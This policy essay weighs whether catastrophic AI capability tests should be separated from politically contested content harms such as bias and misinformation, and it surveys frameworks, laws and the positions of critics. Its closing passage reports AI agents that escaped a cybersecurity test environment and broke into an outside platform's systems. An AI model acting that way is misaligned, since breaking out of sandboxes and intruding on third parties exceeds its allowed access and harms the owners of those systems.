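# Separating Catastrophic Capability Evaluations from Politically Contested Harms in AI Safety Frameworks

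## What safety frameworks test and what the proposal would separate

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer or a public body states which severe risks it tests for in the most capable current ("frontier") models, what level of ability will lead it to act, and what it will then do. These risks are mostly catastrophic: help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over an AI system. Developers also test for harmful output, such as racial bias, false claims about elections, sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. Political parties and countries disagree about some of these harms because their values differ, and a new government may rewrite or abolish a testing programme that includes them. One proposal is therefore to give the catastrophic tests their own document, public body or law, so that they survive changes of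 government.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers twelve companies. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but in 2025 California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) required large developers to have them. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the law has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

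### From threat model to release decision

A framework starts from a threat model, a plausible path from something a model can do to a catastrophe. In a common one for biological weapons, a person with some scientific training wants to make a known pathogen, lacks the practical skill, and gets that help from a chatbot. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which it must add safeguards or halt. The first biological threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold, for novel weapons, is the ability to stand in for one of the perhaps few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

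The developer then evaluates the model through question sets, attempts by testers to get around its restrictions, and trials with human participants. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains in a guide to these methods that every evaluation of biological weapons capability measures a proxy, because testers do not build an actual weapon. Staff use the results to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests, access for vetted users only, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level unless further measures bring the risk down.

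OpenAI went through much of this sequence publicly in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the highest cyber threshold. Although OpenAI had not established that Astra had reached it, the company tightened security, monitored all of the model's agentic uses, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

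Developers differ in how firmly they commit to pausing development. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

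The biological thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. For novices, OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Cyber capability is the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. At OpenAI's highest level, a model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The amount of harm that counts as a catastrophe is less settled. OpenAI's governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while Anthropic has in mind existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

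### Where content harms sit

Content harms include bias, hate speech, misinformation, sexual material and encouragement of self-harm. Developers usually report on them in a system card, the document they publish with a new model. Anthropic's June 2026 card covers child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political even-handedness, social bias and election integrity in one chapter, separate from the cyber tests. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic addresses harms that are not catastrophic through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

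Company safety frameworks already tend to separate catastrophic risks from politically contested harms, so the proposal would change more in government than in industry. Of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared, only Cohere and NVIDIA list unlawful discrimination among the risks they cover, and Cohere also lists child sexual exploitation. Neither company is among the nine whose frameworks contain capability thresholds, but two cases are too few to show that covering more kinds of harm makes thresholds harder to write.

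### A biological uplift study beside a bias test

In January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of the RAND Corporation published a trial in which small teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model. Experts scored the plans for viability. The uplift, meaning the difference in scores between teams with and without the model, was not statistically significant. CSET notes that differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect the outcome than access to the model. The finding applies to models from 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

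The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Anthropic still runs, needs no human participants. Each item describes two people from different social groups, such as an old man and a young man who are both trying to order a taxi with a phone app, and asks which of them struggled with it. In one version, the text gives no clue, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. In the other, an added sentence gives the answer. Besides accuracy, BBQ reports a bias score, which is twice the share of stereotypical answers among those that name a person, minus one. A score of 0 means that the answers lean neither way, and 1 means that they all follow the stereotype. For the version without a clue, the score is multiplied by the error rate, so a model that rarely guesses scores near zero.

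| | Biological uplift study | Bias test |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | A change in what people can do | A pattern in the model's own answers |
| Who judges the answer | Specialists, who ask whether a plan would work | An answer key, whose authors chose the groups and stereotypes |
| What a bad result triggers | Safeguards, restricted access or no release | A worse published score, sometimes new instructions or retraining |

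Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows the difference in consequences. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with the expanded biological safeguards of its strongest models. The card reports election integrity and political even-handedness as scores, with the first slightly lower, within the margin of error, and the second slightly better. Poor content results also lead to repairs. When Claude Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic changed the standing instructions in its chat application and set out to correct the problem in later training.

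Part of the reason is how researchers build content tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 tests and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass and fail rates. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. A pass rate also leaves out how often the situation arises. To include this, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. An older Claude model refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and hateful ones (95.1%), but by this measure users would encounter hateful content about six times as often as self-harm content. Without a scale of severity or an estimate of exposure, a developer has little basis for choosing the score at which to hold a model back.

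Both kinds of test depend on values. Yu and colleagues call all safety benchmarks normative because they rate a model by its potential for harm, and somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Hardly anyone disputes that a pandemic would be harmful. The open questions about catastrophic risk are mostly about facts and forecasts, though the answers can be very uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Days earlier, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), outside reviewers had agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning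 threshold. Experts with extensive access to the company's data could not settle whether a threshold had been crossed, and they could disagree without differing in political values.

### How both kinds came to be called safety

The use of "AI safety" for both kinds of risk dates largely from 2023. In July, leading American developers promised the White House that they would test for biological and cyber risks and for societal risks such as bias. In October, President Biden signed an executive order that called for safety test results on the most powerful models and, in other sections, for action against discrimination by algorithms. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November, and Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute. Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025.

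Companies used the word "safety" just as broadly. OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattack, weapons and model autonomy in its first Preparedness Framework, published that December, and called the framework one part of an approach to safety that also included reducing bias. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks specifically for severe risks, but "safety" kept its broader meaning, and some researchers still use it that way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists offensive cyber capabilities and biased outputs together as examples of safety risks.

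### What separation can mean

Anthropic's system cards put the two kinds of test in separate chapters of one report. Separate documents would divide them more fully, because a developer could revise one without reopening the other. This is useful for documents that change often, such as Anthropic's scaling policy, whose changelog lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. OpenAI uses two documents even for severe risks. Its governance framework covers legal duties in California and the European Union, while its Preparedness Framework covers its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). A company can also separate staff, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it assigned a dedicated team to track catastrophic risks.

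Governments can also assign weapons and cyber tests to one public body, such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and leave discrimination or child protection to the regulators who already handle them. Legislatures can pass separate laws, as California did in 2025 with SB 53 for catastrophic risk and SB 243 for companion chatbots and their responses to suicidal users. Separate bodies and laws address political revision most directly, because a new majority can change a mandate or repeal a statute in one act, putting everything it covers at risk. Dividing a single document into chapters does not protect against this.

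At any of these levels, a category can be moved elsewhere without being dropped. In April 2025, after revising its criteria for tracked risks, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and into the rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Whether such a move keeps the category's substance depends on whether someone must still test for the risk, whether the results are published, and whether a bad result has consequences. If none of these remains true, the category has in practice been dropped, even if a document still mentions it.

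### How contested each content harm is

The political argument for isolation applies to categories where parties or governments disagree about the definition or importance of the harm, and some content harms are much more contested than others. All major parties condemn child sexual abuse material, and nearly every country punishes it. Nobody defends a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide either, but people disagree about age checks, company liability and how a model should talk to an adult in distress.

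People disagree about whether sexual material for adults and hate speech are harmful. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but constitutionally protected speech in the US. Misinformation is even harder to test for, because somebody has to decide what is true, often while the facts are in dispute.

The last two US administrations have taken opposite views of what "bias" in AI means. President Biden's 2023 order addressed systems that disadvantage people by race, sex or disability. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" treated diversity and inclusion measures as a source of distortion in models. A developer that adjusts a model's answers to satisfy the first order may fail to satisfy the second. A government that wanted to remove only the contested categories from a safety programme could still keep child protection, so a plan to remove every content harm needs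 a reason other than political dispute.

Three positions follow from these distinctions. Supporters of isolation would give catastrophic capability evaluations their own document, body or law that excludes content harms, so that a dispute over speech cannot end the evaluations. Supporters of a wide definition hold that AI safety covers all serious harms from AI, including those that model outputs already cause. Supporters of a two-track design would test for both catastrophic capabilities and content harms, and give each its own rules, staff and legal basis.

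## The case for isolating catastrophic evaluations

People with very different views of AI support isolation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher, has warned for more than a decade that AI could cause human extinction. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, is sceptical of most AI regulation. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He later announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a podcast episode, that he was joining OpenAI. The argument for isolation has four premises:

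1. People who disagree about values still agree that mass death and loss of human control would be bad.
2. Opponents will attack a framework that also rules on contested speech.
3. The attack will damage the rest of the framework, including the catastrophic tests.
4. Separation prevents this damage at an acceptable cost.

The argument also assumes that opponents object mainly to rules on speech. If they object to any government testing of AI, removing content harms will not satisfy them.

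### Early warnings

In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator depicted America's founding fathers as Black. *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024), published that March on the news site Semafor, described a White House advisory committee's discussion of what the term should cover. One attendee feared that a wide definition would lump content moderation with bioweapons, and that AI safety would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI". Yudkowsky wanted separate names because "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund and a critic of content moderation, also objected to the shared name, which he thought benefited people preoccupied with diversity.

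Alondra Nelson, who led work on the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed. She told Semafor that AI safety had always had a broad meaning, and that some of its topics, such as fraud against older people and young people's mental health, had support in both parties.

By June, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) described the dispute as partisan. Companies had added imperfect guardrails to reduce bias, lies and hate speech, and many on the right took the Gemini images as proof that they could not trust the companies. Elon Musk was leading an effort to redefine AI safety as the removal of such guardrails.

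Members of the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk, discussed the same danger using a model from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In this model, a few agencies, committees and interest groups can manage an issue for years as a technical matter and change policy in small steps. Once the political parties take up the issue, policy can change suddenly. American gun control followed this path after 1977, when the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to gun rights. Some states later passed stricter laws, and others passed looser ones. Some effective altruists therefore advised neither joining nor attacking researchers on AI bias. The gun example is also somewhat reassuring, because both parties still widely support certain rules, such as barring people under domestic violence restraining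 orders from buying guns.

### Agreement that catastrophe is bad

In April 2024, the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran joined Jack Reed, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, in proposing federal oversight of the most advanced models. They acknowledged warnings about disinformation, bias and election integrity in their letter (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024), but their framework covered only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Developers would need a licence to release a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the licence evaluation "would only consider" safeguards against those four threats. The senators wanted their framework to exist "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" proposals on other risks. They and Maggie Hassan later introduced a bill based on the framework (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, *Romney, Reed,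 Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*), but Congress did not pass it.

Some conservative commentators also take these risks seriously. Townhall's *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (2025) lists Senator Josh Hawley, Governor Ron DeSantis and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson among those on the right who had taken up the cause of AI safety and security. An article from the Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas, urges Congress to make vetting mandatory, with attention to cybersecurity.

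There is less agreement about loss of control. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked the senators to add loss of control to their framework, because systems that people cannot control could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues for a permanent testing institute but dismisses fears of out-of-control AI as "science fantasy". Both documents predate the much more capable models of 2026.

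Shared values do not guarantee support for a policy. As *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* points out, campaigners against climate change appealed to universal values, but the issue still divided Americans by party. Their policies threatened particular industries and resembled what the left already wanted. The first premise would therefore help little if Republicans and Democrats agreed that an AI catastrophe would be terrible but disagreed about whether the danger was real or whether the government should test for it.

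### Attacks on rules about speech

Ball blames the Biden administration for many Republicans' hostility to AI safety. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional after the November 2024 election, he argued that the administration treated every policy as a chance to advance all its other priorities. His main example was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that recommends, among other things, consulting advocacy and environmental groups about equity and the planet. Ball thought this approach had already alienated so many Republicans that some wanted to disband the US AI Safety Institute.

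Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, combined the two kinds of harm in a single attack. In his July 2024 statement, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he mocked the idea of a bureaucracy that would stop AI from "spreading disinformation, promoting bias, accelerating climate change" and annihilating humanity. The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, calls the language of AI safety "a smokescreen for political censorship".

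Some rules on content win conservative support, however. In the same statement, Cruz promoted a bill against sexually explicit deepfakes that he had written with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how child protection drew other Republicans towards AI regulation. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws because it would have undone a Texas law protecting children. A framework that keeps child protection can therefore gain allies.

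A narrow framework that attracted as much hostility as a wide one would be stronger evidence against the second premise. Parts of Cruz's statement suggest that this could happen. He called existential dangers "all theoretical" and accused large companies of exaggerating those dangers to obtain regulation that would protect them from competitors. Both objections would apply to a licence that covered only weapons and cyberattacks.

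### How an attack spreads

The US AI Safety Institute is the main example of damage by association. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* in early 2025 that many people in Washington believed the institute was helping to make AI woke. He knew of no institute publication that fit this description. Most of its staff worried about catastrophic risk, while its parent agency, NIST, dealt with bias and misinformation. Ball wanted to keep the institute and increase its funding, and asked whether its work should end because the Biden administration had "polluted the notion of AI safety".

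Rob Reich, a political philosopher who worked at the institute until January 2025, thought its narrow focus had helped it. In a talk that March, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) called the concentration on national security "a helpful feature" and said the institute's expertise was as useful to President Trump as it had been to President Biden. The two accounts are compatible, because the institute's reputation put it at risk while its actual work gave the new administration a reason to keep it. Three months later, the administration renamed the institute instead of closing it. But if Ball is right about the source of the bad reputation, the tests need both a narrow focus and a name and parent body that people do not associate with disputes over speech.

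The same problem can affect companies. After the US defence department called Anthropic woke, Max Winga, who campaigns about the risks of superintelligence, blamed experts who had entered partisan politics. Winga also thought that the attention given to stopping AIs from "saying bad words" was hurting technical safety research. Anthropic was called woke even though it already kept its scaling policy separate from its rules on content.

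Legislators can, however, remove contested provisions and leave the tests in place. In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee considered a bill to give the institute a permanent legal basis. MeriTalk, a government technology site, reported that Cruz complained that NIST's latest guidance listed misinformation, environmental damage and bias as risks, and said the bill would create "a radical AI Safety Institute". The committee approved the bill anyway. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported that the committee first adopted a Cruz amendment to prohibit federal guidance that AI should be "designed in an equitable way". Congress did not enact the bill, but in committee at least, senators could reject the equity language and still support the tests. If governments usually did the same, the third premise would be false.

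The most serious threat to the institute in early 2025 came from a White House memo suggesting that federal agencies consider firing probationary employees. Nearly all of the institute's staff were probationary because they had been hired recently. Ball called the threat existential, though the administration later clarified that it was not ordering agencies to dismiss these employees. A narrower mandate would not have protected the institute from such a cut, which had little to do with its subject matter.

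### The cost of separation

Supporters of isolation may still want governments to address content harms. The four senators did not rule out other laws, and Ball thinks existing law already prohibits most of the harms that worry legislators. If he is right, courts and regulators could still act on discrimination after it is removed from a safety framework.

Britain has shown how a government can divide the categories. According to *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, Britain's renamed institute covers harms with a clear perpetrator, including bioweapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not bias or freedom of speech. The new mandate therefore drops the most disputed categories while keeping child sexual abuse, a content harm that almost everyone condemns.

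It would count against the fourth premise if nobody tested for a content harm after the separation, or if an isolated body declined anyway, because separation would then have drawbacks without protecting the body. The US centre may be an example of such a decline. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes it as tiny, without a permanent leader, and no longer publishing its research.

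A narrow mandate can also create a political dispute. A writer for The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative news site, accepts that AI-assisted bioweapons and cyberwar are real concerns but warns against giving any administration the power to approve models. The writer cites a 2013 inspector general's report on the tax authority's treatment of conservative groups as evidence that officials may use such powers against their opponents. People who distrust the government for this reason may fear a licensing office even if its mandate does not include speech.

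### Staff, measurement and secrets

Other arguments for isolation would apply even if nobody attacked safety frameworks. Few people can test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, and most of them work outside government. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) finds that the same is true of most of the expertise needed in an AI-related national security crisis. Reich recalled that the US institute had 20 to 25 staff in mid-2024 and ran on spare money from the Commerce Department's budget. Stanford paid his salary. A year later, the centre's annual funding was about $10 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a larger body with 80 to 150 technical staff and $67 million to $155 million a year.

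Albergotti draws a comparison with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects American workers from physical harm and would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain people who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. The comparison is strongest for resources that both kinds of AI test use, such as engineers, computing time and managers' attention, and weaker for specialists, because a virologist would not write questions about stereotypes anyway.

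The second argument is that catastrophic capabilities are easier to measure than contested harms. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a threshold for models that can guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. Experts can test whether a model has reached the threshold, and the developer knows in advance what follows if it has. Ball contrasts such testing with Colorado's SB 205, a law on discrimination by AI systems. He says the law mainly makes businesses write long reports about their efforts to prevent every conceivable harm, and that nobody can tell when a report is good enough.

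But Ball objects to vague laws, and a law on catastrophic risk can be vague too. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering has an exact answer key, while outside reviewers with extensive access could not determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold for automated research. The advantage of a catastrophic test is that developers more often attach a consequence to the result. The Federation of American Scientists says that even people who doubt a particular danger often support better evaluations, since the results could prove them right.

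Some weapons tests also require classified information. For example, testers need it to judge whether a model's advice on designing a nuclear weapon is correct. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced a group that included experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and from the National Security Agency. Certain evaluations also require the model's weights, which foreign governments may try to steal. The Federation of American Scientists therefore recommends a facility with no connection to outside networks and enough security to withstand attacks by other states. It cites estimates suggesting that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, far fewer than developers use in training.

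Unlike weapons tests, bias tests do not need secrecy, and they benefit from publication because people who disagree about stereotypes can inspect the questions. Secrecy also has a drawback for weapons tests, since outsiders cannot check the results. The need for secrecy justifies separate staff and computers, which a two-track design would also provide, but it does not by itself justify excluding content harms from a country's safety policy.

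### Cooperation between states

Governments that disagree about speech may still be able to test for the same weapons risks. Brookings notes that DeepSeek's models refuse to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, in line with Chinese censorship. Beijing and Washington would have to agree on whether that refusal is a fault to share a standard for political content, but not to share a test for help with a pathogen.

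Reich described two ways to design the international network of safety institutes, which launched in November 2024 with ten members and without China. Governments could base it on democracy and human rights, which would exclude China, or on the science of testing for dangers that every country wants to avoid, which would favour admitting any government that wished to join. He saw good arguments for both. Isolating catastrophic evaluations makes the scientific design easier, but it cannot remove rival militaries' reluctance to reveal what their models can do. The case for isolation would be much weaker if rival states proved no more willing to share weapons-related tests than to agree on rules for speech.

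### Does isolation reward the attacker?

The main objection to this strategy is that concessions invite further demands. If opponents can get bias tests removed by attacking them, they have a reason to attack the next category. Some opponents wanted more than a new name and a narrower mission for the US institute. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group, complained in *Initiative #7* (2025) that the Trump administration had "simply rebranded" the institute instead of dismantling it.

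Supporters of isolation reply that the separation is right on its merits. Yudkowsky wanted different names because the problems are different, and the four senators chose their narrow scope before President Trump returned to office. Some people who care most about present harms also reject the shared label. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* argues that they should resist it because activists who want to challenge how AI companies take data and labour could end up with only technical audits.

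A second reply concerns the people whom attackers are trying to persuade. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* assumes that hostile groups will try to make the issue partisan whatever its supporters do, and advises supporters not to make this easier. *You're an AI Expert, Not an Influencer* explains that an AI company can avoid answering an individual expert's argument about extinction by telling politicians that the expert opposes them on an unrelated issue. On this view, Ball does not need to win over those who want to abolish all testing. He hopes for narrow alliances with Republicans who dislike rules on speech but could accept tests for bioweapons.

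This reply works only if there are enough such people and they are worth more than the allies lost through isolation. One commenter on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* thought that avoiding the left had been a serious mistake, because the left's distrust of commercial motives might have kept safety researchers from joining the companies now racing to build advanced AI. The essay's author answered that Republicans held power and that many on the left did not believe AI would be transformative. MRC Free Speech America did make further demands after the name change, but the administration kept the centre open.

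## The case for keeping a wide definition of safety

Supporters of a wide definition object to isolation even where it saves the tests it is meant to protect. If a government kept its weapons tests but dropped everything else, they would ask who now checks the systems that screen job applicants, refer patients to specialists or talk to teenagers at night. In their view, AI safety exists to prevent harm from AI, so even a programme that lasts falls short if it ignores most of the people AI harms today.

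### What the concept is for

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a wide definition in philosophical detail. It proposes the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition sets no minimum severity, so a study of racial bias and a study of bioweapons belong to the same field. It excludes work on whether a company's power over its users is legitimate, or on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, because that work has aims other than preventing harm.

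Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked. But they argue that in practice the field often uses a narrower one, the Catastrophic Conception, which limits AI safety wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. They cite, for example, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and other prominent researchers that describes the AI safety problem as the possibility that advanced systems will threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity.

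Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the definitions by conceptual engineering, which means working out which concept would best serve a stated set of purposes, whatever people currently mean by the word. They want a definition of safety that explains what makes established safety research a single field and helps reduce the harm that AI does.

The Catastrophic Conception, which defines safety in terms of catastrophe, fits existing research poorly because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods work for harms of any size. Researchers can study a model's internal workings to look for deception or for discrimination. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both, so a definition based on catastrophe separates problems that have the same cause.

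For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine one research community that ranks projects and chooses expert advisers only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and another that considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The second community automatically ranks work on present harms lower, however effective that work is. This narrow definition also favours insiders, because an experiment on a current model counts as safety research only with the added assumption that its result will hold for future models. If two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that already believed in catastrophic risk would be likely to add that assumption. Companies could also use the narrow definition to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

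Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that both kinds of research belong at the same conferences and that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They expect the objection that catastrophic risks would then get less attention, and they answer that research on these risks would lose only its automatic priority. A community that ranks projects on their merits would still put this research first if it prevented more harm than other work, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it does not.

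The isolationists' best reply is that legislatures do not rank projects this way, and that a hostile majority may cancel the whole programme. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are also defining a field of research, and laws can apply to only part of a wide field. Public health, for example, covers both smoking and smallpox, but governments keep the remaining smallpox samples under special rules.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini write in a footnote that safety research assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. Work that challenges either assumption often falls outside the field. This gives isolationists another argument, because the parties dispute whether outcomes in the contested categories are harmful, and the Safety Conception gives no way to settle that dispute. The case for a wide definition is therefore stronger as advice to universities, funders and companies than as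 a guide to writing a law that a new majority will leave unchanged.

### Whose harm counts as a catastrophe

A second argument for the wide definition is that the people with the power to decide which harms are catastrophic may be influenced by their own position. Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that the scope of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They draw on Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats prosperous white men as if they were all of humanity. AI safety may then overlook harms that rarely affect these men, even though it promises to protect everyone.

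Researchers have documented many such harms. A health algorithm already in use referred too few Black patients for extra care, and language models have made racist judgements about people based on their dialect. Yet Silva and Oduro point out that most frontier safety frameworks contain no threshold that requires a developer to act when a model systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice. NVIDIA's framework, however, requires an independent ethics committee to review cases of unlawful discrimination at scale, so developers can attach consequences to this kind of harm.

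Silva and Oduro object to how some prominent figures rank the risks of AI. In 2023, an interviewer asked the physicist Max Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark replied that once humanity is extinct, all these other issues "cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro argue that the ranking depends on who defines catastrophe. They consider anti-Black racism, which served to justify slavery and colonialism, already catastrophic.

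An isolationist can accept that history and still defend Tegmark's ranking. An engineered pandemic would kill Black people too, possibly in greater numbers where health care is worse, so a person can rank it first without valuing anyone's life less. Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake, not how severe it is, but their evidence is a count of topics in the abstracts of conference papers, which does not measure severity. Catastrophic risks have not displaced all other research either, since the catastrophic topics they list account for only about 1% of the safety papers they counted. *Brainrot* (2026) finds that discrimination and hate speech have always been a main safety concern for developers, although this describes companies' stated priorities and not how well they dealt with the problem.

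Silva and Oduro also follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the safety movement's ideas about intelligence to eugenics. Even if that history is right, a government cannot use it to judge whether a test of an AI model's ability to help with pathogens works.

Proponents' best evidence is that safety measures can themselves cause harm. Several studies found that toxicity filters, or in one case alignment training (which teaches a model how to behave), harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these results as ethics findings, although safety measures had caused the harm. Filters that a developer adds because a model has crossed a weapons threshold could cause similar harm, and a body that tests only whether they stop dangerous requests would not detect it.

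### Safety engineering and military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, make the argument from power in engineering terms. They begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped invent modern risk analysis. Starr held that a society must first decide how much risk it will tolerate, and that engineers then estimate whether a system stays within that limit. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should provide only the estimate and elected institutions should make the decision. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now both estimate the risk and choose how many deaths are acceptable.

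Starr also distinguished societal risk, the probability of an event that kills many people, from individual risk, one person's chance of dying in a given year. He observed that autocratic governments and armies give too much weight to societal risk, whereas democracies consider both. Catastrophic thresholds cover societal risk but can miss deaths that occur one at a time. A chatbot that contributed to one suicide a week would be involved in more than 50 deaths a year without meeting OpenAI's single-incident test for catastrophe.

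Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for giving established engineering terms weaker meanings. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting because it meets a target that has already been set. Khlaaf and Myers West say Google DeepMind's framework instead uses safety cases to produce the targets. Engineers also state their targets as numbers. At the strictest of four standard levels, a safety function may fail between once in 100,000 and once in 10,000 of the times it is needed. In their frontier frameworks, AI developers promise to prevent "large-scale catastrophe" but give no comparable figure.

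Khlaaf and Myers West fear that officials will mistake a capability evaluation for proof that a model is fit for military use, and they see the same danger in the approach of Britain's renamed institute. They report that Israeli forces in Gaza used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations when identifying targets, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic. In July 2026, the institute and the monitoring group Airwars published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a project on how armies link several flawed algorithms and how errors in one carry into the next. Testing whether a model can help a terrorist make a pathogen does not measure the risk that its mistranslations will get civilians killed. A framework that isolates catastrophic tests for the sake of national security could therefore leave out deaths caused by the agencies responsible for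 that security.

Isolationists can answer much of this without widening the definition. Who sets a threshold is a separate question from what it covers. California's legislature passed a narrow law, and the four senators proposed a narrow licence, so elected institutions can take these decisions away from companies. Armies also have their own testing rules, which Khlaaf and Myers West want to preserve. An isolated testing body would not weaken those rules if it stated plainly in its reports that passing a weapons test does not make a model fit for combat.

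Events have also weakened a central claim of the 2025 paper, that the capabilities developers worry about are speculative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In interviews listed by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf blamed a badly specified task and an insecure test environment, and called the story of machines going rogue a distraction. Khlaaf may be right about the causes, but cyber and loss-of-control evaluations exist to find this kind of danger, whether it comes from a model's goals or its developer's carelessness.

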